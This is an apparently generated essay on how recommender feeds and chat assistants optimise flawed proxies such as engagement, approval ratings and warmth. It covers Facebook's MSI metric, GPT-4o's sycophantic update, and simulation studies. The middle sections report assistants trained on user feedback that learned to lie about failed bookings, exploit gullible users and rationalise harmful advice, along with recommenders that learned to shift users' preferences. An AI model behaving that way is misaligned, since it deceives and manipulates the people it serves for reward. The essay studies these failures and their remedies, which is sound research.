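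It is unclear how often feeds have such errors. Kwa and colleagues tested models that score chatbot answers, and most of their results looked light-tailed. They also think errors in practice are probably not independent of value. They note that a reward with an upper limit prevents the failure. The predicted probability of a like cannot exceed 1, but predicted viewing time has no limit unless engineers add one. A phone left playing all night could therefore produce a very large error.

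### What the score leaves out

A score can fail even if it contains no errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but includes only some of them in a system's goal. The attributes compete for limited resources, such as users' attention and screen space.

In their example, the designer of a feed cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus quality of engagement. The starting values here are invented.

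| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Variety | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, trading wellbeing for revenue is worthwhile. Lowering wellbeing from 7 to 6 frees 49 − 36 = 13 units of resources, while raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3. After the midpoint, each further gain in revenue is smaller than the loss in wellbeing, but the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

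Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, if a system completely optimises a fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute utility depends on, utility eventually falls below any chosen level.

- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of possible states with at least a given utility must be compact, whatever that utility is. One way to meet this condition is for each attribute to bring less and less benefit for the resources it uses.
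- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table nothing falls below zero, so the total drops only to 14.1.

The theorem describes the end of the process, and a company that stopped halfway would have done very well. The theorem also assumes that attributes compete, whereas a feed that reconnects old friends might increase both use and wellbeing. Leaving Facebook improved people's mood only slightly, so the average user of an existing feed seems far from the disaster in the theorem.

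One possible remedy in the model is to hold the omitted attributes at their current level while the system improves the rest. Another is for the designer to update the goal as conditions change. In the example, the designer should first raise revenue and quality of engagement, because they bring the most utility for the resources they use, and switch to variety and wellbeing after the midpoint. This requires noticing that wellbeing has fallen from 7 to 5. In the model, the designer can see all the attributes, but a real platform would have to infer wellbeing from surveys.

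A score may also record whether someone likes an item but not how much. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a feed that offers a user two items at a time. Popular items have the same moderate value for everyone, apart from random variation. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else, so that their average value is zero:

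value to a fan = (1 − p)/p

The user picks whichever item seems best, or neither. The platform counts engagement as 1 if the user picks anything.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing those items, so it never finds out who the fans are. For example, suppose popular items are worth 1. If 5% of users are fans of niche items, those items are worth 19 to them. A feed with two popular items gets a click 84% of the time, and a fan who sees a niche item clicks almost every time, so raising the value from 1 to 19 adds only about 16 percentage points of engagement. A user who dislikes niche items clicks only 76% of the time when shown one item of each kind.

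One proposal is to start with one item of each kind and switch to two popular ones if the user's choices suggest that they are not a fan. This reduces engagement by 0.12% and increases users' total utility by 53.4% when the platform values the next interaction at 99% of the present one. If the platform valued only the present interaction, engagement would fall by 10.6% and total utility would rise by 29.3%.

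The large gain in utility depends on the assumption that niche items always have an average value of zero, so the rarer the fans are, the more each fan must value the item. At p = 1%, a niche item is worth 99 times as much to a fan as a popular one. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with other distributions of value, but they did not test the method on real users. The method is attractive in practice because the platform never has to measure value and only has to offer some variety and observe what people choose.

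### Changing the answers

An indicator can also rise because someone has found an easier way to raise it than by improving the state behind it. Suppose that a survey gets 150 good ratings and 50 bad ones. If a new feed makes dissatisfied users half as likely to bother answering, the share of good ratings rises from 75% to 86%, although nobody is more satisfied. A system trained to raise that percentage would learn to keep the new feed. (A chatbot can get better ratings by flattering the people who rate it.)

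Content producers also respond to what a platform rewards, sometimes in ways the platform did not intend, as happened with Facebook's largest attempt to rank for wellbeing.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited wellbeing as the reason, writing that research showed that using social media to connect with people we care about "can be good for our well-being" (GBH, 2018). Fortune (2018) reported that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful interactions. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

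Facebook cannot record whether an interaction is meaningful, so it used comments, reshares and reactions as proxies. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, explained that the feed would favour posts likely to start a discussion, such as a friend's request for advice. He anticipated some gaming, and said Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

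The details emerged in 2021 from documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's article on the documents, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a comment of at least about five words was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

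This formula does not distinguish kind comments from cruel ones. A six-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as nine likes before any multiplier. Facebook had weighted reactions heavily because they suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression, but that impression could be anger. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an employee asked early on whether the extra weight would bring more controversial posts into the feed.

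Facebook chose the points in little more than a month, drawing on a survey and experiments. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who the feedback came from than what form it took, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post, so the points partly measured what keeps people posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

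The company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. By that standard the change worked, because it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose.

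### What Facebook's staff found

The change had some of the intended benefits. One internal memo said that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances and more meaningful to users. But according to the documents described by Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse.

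That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive material. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own analysis in November supported part of his complaint. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true of 13 other publishers and websites.

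Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they may have found it easier to blame the algorithm than to take responsibility for their campaigns.

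Employees proposed changes to the formula, including a reduction in "downstream MSI", a term that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Tests showed that reducing it for posts about politics and health helped to limit false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change to other content. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points and announced in September 2020 that it would fall to zero.

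Facebook introduced MSI in the name of wellbeing, but the metric also became a reason not to make at least one change that might have improved wellbeing. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, summarises an internal experiment that turned off automatic video playback. The researcher thought that doing this worldwide might be good for users' wellbeing but would be difficult, because it would immediately lower MSI and shorten sessions.

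### The company's reply

Facebook disputed this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw News Feed ranking, said people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested several versions before the launch and that the change was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

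In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking" from leaked material. He argued that a proposed fix can have downsides worse than the problem it solves, so a company that does not adopt one is not necessarily ignoring its research. He also pointed out that researchers had not settled how social media affects wellbeing.

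Clegg was right about the research, and Facebook's own large survey had detected no effect of the new ranking on general wellbeing. It is therefore safer to say that the change did not detectably improve wellbeing than to say that it damaged it. The documents more strongly support the narrower conclusion that comments and reshares were poor indicators of meaningful interaction and became worse once publishers and political parties competed for them.

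The ranking's effect on what publishers and parties posted is harder to establish, because the new formula applied to all of them at once, leaving no comparison group. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an outside study of posts by local US party organisations. Total shares of Republican posts rose to twice those of Democratic posts in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought ranking changes might have caused this but said it was difficult to be sure.

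### Changing the person

A recommender that learns from long-term results can find another way to raise its reward, which is to make people easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They draw a diagram of what affects what, in which the intended route runs from a recommendation to a click to a reward. There is also a longer route:

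recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

The longer route gives the system an incentive to change the user's interests. To act on this incentive, the system only has to learn that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later. It does not need to represent those interests or plan to manipulate anyone. By their definition, a system tampers if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change people's interests.

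Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with simulated users. A recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Seeing posts from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

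Tampering can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 5% in relative terms (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the first ten posts were right-wing instead, they would get only about one click, but they would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post to 0.4 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The remaining twenty left-wing posts would then get about 13 clicks, for a total of about 14.

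The trained system learned such a strategy. In the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist posts to find out which type of user it had. In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now wanted even more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed would polarise them. The system used the same strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

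A much simpler recommender, which chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then used only the most successful source, earned similar rewards. The system could therefore have done well without tampering, but it learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it.

Protecting the reward formula would not have helped, because the system never altered it and the clicks were real. Designers could instead reward the system for recommending what users would have clicked on according to an earlier model of their interests. But people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed, and someone who had just become interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

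### Penalising changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to discourage tampering with users' preferences without ruling out all change in them. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. The company can then examine the predicted changes before releasing the recommender.

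Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues avoid a full answer by treating two possibilities as relatively safe. One is that preferences stay as they were at the start, and the other is that they change as they would if the feed showed items at random, which the researchers call a "natural" shift. The system then earns a reward for choosing items that the user would also have valued under those preferences:

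reward = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

In the simulation, some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to serve. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed nearly everyone towards one such preference. A recommender that considered only the next choice pushed users the same way, though less strongly, so a short horizon did not prevent the problem. The penalty had a large effect on the long-horizon system.

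| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, people were very engaged by items that their earlier selves would, on average, have given a slightly negative value. With it, engagement fell by about 30%, a considerable loss for a company. The total of the three values rose from about 6 to about 16, but the penalised system was trained to increase that total, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked, not that people would be better off.

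The penalty also discourages good changes in people's preferences. If someone discovers through a feed that they love opera, and neither their initial preferences nor a random feed would have led them there, the system loses reward for a good recommendation. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

No direct field evidence shows a commercial recommender learning to tamper with its users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and they deliberately built their simulation so that tampering would be rewarded. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated recommenders designed to change users' political beliefs, but said the thesis was not meant to prove that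 this was happening.

Experiments with real feeds test only part of the idea. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a feed's content can affect political attitudes, while NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that the three-month trials on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 did not notably change them. Neither result shows whether a recommender has learned to exploit such effects. A platform could test this by randomly assigning people to recommenders with short or long horizons and asking both groups about their interests over several months. If the long-horizon system moved people towards interests that are easier to serve, and earned more engagement as a result, that would be evidence of tampering.

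### Are latent goals more exposed?

Wellbeing and empathy are arguably more prone to proxy failure than minutes of use or hours slept, because they are latent states that people can observe only through indicators. An indicator can change while the state stays the same, and no later event reveals the mistake.

The claim about indicators is true by definition, but it separates the two kinds of goal less sharply than it seems to. When a recommender ranks videos, it has to predict future clicks just as it has to predict future survey answers, and if it picks the videos with the highest predictions, those predictions will be too high in either case. The difference is that a platform can later count the clicks it got, whereas a survey answer, even once collected, is only evidence of the state the platform cares about.

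Indicators can change independently of the state they are meant to measure, as the comments on Facebook did. How easily this happens depends on the indicator. A publisher can provoke a comment with a single post, but would find it much harder to influence how a randomly chosen person answers a questionnaire next month. Observable quantities have this problem too. The students in Turkey who practised with an ordinary chatbot got much better practice scores without learning more, and a company can increase its "views" by loosening the definition, though anyone who knows about the change can use the logs to count views under the old definition.

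Later events can provide evidence that a latent goal was missed, but no single event can prove it. Within months of MSI's launch, Facebook's surveys suggested that something had gone wrong, and publishers, political parties and the company's own analysts soon added to the evidence. Facebook's executives could still reply, with some justification, that the research on wellbeing was inconclusive. Nobody could make that reply about the sleep reminders in China, because the logs showed that more people were watching at 3 a.m. A latent goal leaves more room for disagreement, which may help a bad proxy survive. The angry reaction, for example, kept some weight in MSI for more than two and a half years after the launch.

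One objection is that latent goals may not be especially vulnerable, because observable measures often fail too. People use misleading headlines to get clicks, and Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes hoaxes that attracted many comments and reshares even though people told the company they did not want to see hoaxes.

The clicks on a misleading headline are real, so the headline would be a success if the company wanted only clicks. It counts as a failure because the company wanted satisfied readers, which is a latent goal. The example therefore supports the argument rather than undermining it. Fake clicks from automated accounts are a better counterexample, since they corrupt the record of an observable outcome. A company can remove them if it can tell which accounts are automated, which is a matter of fact even when it is hard to determine.

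The objection is stronger as an argument against going back to clicks. If a platform wants its users to be well but stops measuring wellbeing because the indicators are unreliable, it is still exposed to proxy failure. It is in the same position as the designer who maximised revenue and engagement without seeing that wellbeing was falling. Likes, comments and reshares had all suggested that Facebook's users were interested in the hoaxes, and the company found out that people disliked them only by surveying tens of thousands of users.

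## Chat assistants trained on approval and empathy

Facebook judged posts by the reactions they drew, and companies that make chat assistants such as ChatGPT partly judge replies the same way. A feed picks from existing posts while an assistant writes each reply, but both determine what one person sees next, and their developers need a way to score that choice.

In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the assistant to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely. Companies may combine several such reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals influence the assistant's replies, much as the weights in a value function influence what appears in a feed.

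Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, use the term "alignment myopia" for training that follows people's immediate preferences and neglects later consequences. They treat recommender systems as a warning, since platforms that switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value" mostly measured that value by whether people came back. The problem could be worse for assistants, because an assistant can write whatever would please a particular person, and people often tell it what they believe and worry about.

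### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company had recognised the problem by that Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

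The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included newer data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering reply's score. The candid reply still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.04.

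OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small randomised trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive response from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

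OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help if people tire of flattery, but some may stay satisfied with it.

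Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Training on simulated approval

An experiment can isolate the effect of training on such ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the researchers started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the good and bad ratings. The simulated users asked for emotional support, for help with a booking, for advice on a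 risky choice, or for political opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed, users gave bad ratings if the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful plans that users were keen on.

Not every real user would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the emotional-support experiment with a set of users of whom only 2% did. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the assistant, and described the others as independent. The trained assistant behaved badly with the susceptible 2% and appropriately with nearly everyone else. It still learned to tell the two groups apart when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

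The simulated recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans had to show users different posts to find out which type they were. A chat assistant can pick this up from what a person writes. Paid raters are harder to target this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

When only 2% of users are susceptible, harm to them hardly changes an average. An assistant trained with that share of susceptible users scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it did before training.

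The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, it replaced false reports of success with attempts to talk users out of booking.

The researchers also let one of the trained assistants write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the assistant nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is poor evidence of intent. This also means that a developer could not rely on an assistant's stated concern for a user as a sign that it was serving that user.

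All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a few susceptible users if they reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would reward such replies.

### Warmth and accuracy

Some companies want their assistants to sound caring, and a model can learn this by imitation, without being rewarded for anyone's approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

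Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
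|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem. To check whether retraining itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

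According to the researchers, people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that imitates their warmth also learns to avoid contradicting users. Developers could train an assistant to be both warm and accurate, but they would have to measure its accuracy in conversations where someone is sad or mistaken.

The warmth measure assessed language by comparing how well a text suited a friend or mentor with how well it suited a stranger or examiner. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer. The measure did not cover whether a reply helped anyone.

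A developer could instead reward the assistant for its effect on the user. A second language model would play a troubled user and rate that user's mood after each reply, and the assistant would earn a reward when the rating rose. These ratings are easy to collect, but they don't measure a real person's mood. Each predicts what someone who fits a short description would report, so it has the weaknesses of a mood questionnaire plus the errors of the prediction. The assistant could also raise the ratings by finding phrases that the simulator responds to unusually well.

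Even an accurate mood score would measure only whether a reply made someone feel better, not whether it suited their situation or helped them understand other people better.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Quarrels are a good test of this difference, because a reply that comforts one person may make them less willing to consider the other person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models approved of what the person had done in 51% of cases on average. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models did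 so 48 percentage points more often on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. The researchers had set up the assistant either to affirm the user's actions, about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove of them. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

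| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received flattering replies. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

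Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the flattering assistant more and were 13% more inclined to return. A company choosing between the two assistants by ratings or expected return visits would have picked the one that left people less willing to make up. Practice scores in the Turkish school experiment were misleading in the same way.

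Changing the tone from friendly to machine-like made no detectable difference to people's judgement of the conflict. Telling them that the reply came from an AI instead of a person also made no detectable difference to their judgement, although they trusted the reply less. Their judgement depended on whether the reply endorsed their actions. Training a model to sound warm is therefore risky mainly because it can change what the model endorses.

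The experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. In the live conversations, the assistant had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions just after a single exchange, so the "dependence" in their title refers to trust and a wish to return, not an observed habit.

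### Advice and later wellbeing

Researchers have to ask people again later to find out whether advice from an assistant improved their lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did so in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, and randomly assigned each to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

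By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations had also produced some suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. When the assistant had personal details about them, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires and scales, including the WHO-5, into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies. At the second survey they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so a large benefit from discussing problems is unlikely. The early gap arose because talking about hobbies had briefly cheered people up, not because advice had made people miserable.

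Those who followed the advice were more likely to say that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale. Their wellbeing had also improved more than that of people who ignored it. But the pattern was just as strong among people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion helps, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better anyway. A company that surveyed only people who had asked for advice would miss this comparison and might take the pattern as proof that its assistant works.

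The study had no group that went without a conversation, so it cannot show whether talking to the assistant was better than having no conversation. It also tested one short session with extra safety filters, and a single conversation might not change anyone's life, even with an excellent therapist.

Other evidence is more favourable to assistants. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked language models' advice above the most popular Reddit replies, including for effectiveness. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were much less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons, so they did not follow it blindly. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate number of social contacts. None of this contradicts the British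 result, since good advice may still affect general wellbeing too little to detect after three weeks.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

One proposal is to delay the rating until the person has seen what the advice led to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated shoppers who asked a chatbot which product to buy. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. They defined the true value of the conversation as follows.

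- Buying nothing is worth 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the feature the shopper needs is worth −1.
- Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If the cheapest costs $800 and the shopper pays $1,000, the value is 0.8.

A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can influence that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no television on offer has the resolution the shopper wants, but the chatbot claims that one does. The shopper is 90% sure that the claim is true and expects a suitable purchase to be worth 0.8. Their expected value is

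0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62

The purchase's true value is −1. An honest reply would have led to no purchase and a value of 0, so training on immediate ratings favours the false claim. In the experiment, satisfaction rose steadily during this training while true value fell below zero.

In the alternative method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating. Under this method, true value and satisfaction rose together, and a test with human participants also favoured it. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the shopper believes about the product.

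That protection is hard to extend to wellbeing. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says about it, but a conversation about a quarrel can change how someone feels and thinks. The simulator would have to account for the conversation to predict their wellbeing. If it wrongly assumed that reassured people stay happy, the assistant would learn to reassure. Testing that assumption would require following real people for months.

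### A mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose following up with people themselves. Their paper, *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argues that companies should offer at least one mode for people who want an assistant to serve their long-term interests, and leave the ordinary assistant as it is for tasks such as coding. In the new mode, users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. When it disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it.

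Days or weeks after a conversation, volunteers would answer questions about things such as regret and progress towards their goals. Because these answers arrive slowly, Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting someone to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model that predicts later outcomes from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by what people later say about them. The first two only stand in for later outcomes, so researchers would have to check them against those outcomes before relying on them.

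Denton and colleagues propose a similar change across the field, which they call long-horizon alignment. They want developers to use diaries and surveys that follow the same people over time, and to weigh immediate usefulness against effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and independence. They report that such evidence usually arrives after developers have built a model and rarely influences its training or tests. Both papers argue for a programme of research, and neither tests an assistant trained in the way it recommends.

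### Paternalism, privacy and weak signals

Critics may find an assistant that pushes back for someone's own good intrusive or moralising, and people disagree about what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users can consent by choosing a challenging assistant in advance, much as they might set a limit on tomorrow's screen time. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people's choices. The option might also miss those who need it most, since someone who enjoys constant agreement has little reason to choose an assistant that challenges them.

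The privacy objection is harder to answer with consent alone. To learn from later outcomes, a company would have to link what people told an assistant about their health or marriage with reports of how their lives went afterwards. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this. The criticism is fair, but it does not make the additional records safer. The assistant would also learn from an unusual group of people if it used only volunteers' data.

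The signal is also weak. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 survey answers in each group. If only 2% of people responded, as on one of Google's recommenders, a company would have to ask 315,000 people per group. A service with hundreds of millions of users could do that to compare two versions of an assistant, although those who answered might differ from those who did not. It could not do that for every reply, so, as with feeds, it would be hard to work out during training which replies had helped.

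Instead of retraining an existing assistant, a company could add reminders, warnings and a choice of roles, which is quicker and easier to reverse. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this would last, because a model trained for approval would keep counteracting these features. Experiments by Williams and colleagues lend their doubt some support, since blocking one way of getting good ratings sometimes led the assistant to a subtler one.

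## Checking a latent target against outside evidence

If a feed or an assistant finds a subtle way to earn good ratings without making users better off, the problem will not show up in the ratings. To check for it, a company needs an external corroborating signal, meaning evidence about users' wellbeing from a source that the recommender does not control or train on. Examples include a wristband's record of sleep and a university survey. The external signal can be less accurate than the company's own, as long as its errors have different causes.

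### Two surveys with separate errors

Suppose a platform asks people about their wellbeing inside its app, and a research institute asks the same people by post. Let V be a person's true wellbeing, X₁ their answer in the app and X₂ their answer by post:

X₁ = V + e₁

X₂ = V + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent of V and of each other, and all three have a variance of 1. Each answer then has a variance of 2. The two answers share only V, so their correlation is 1/2.

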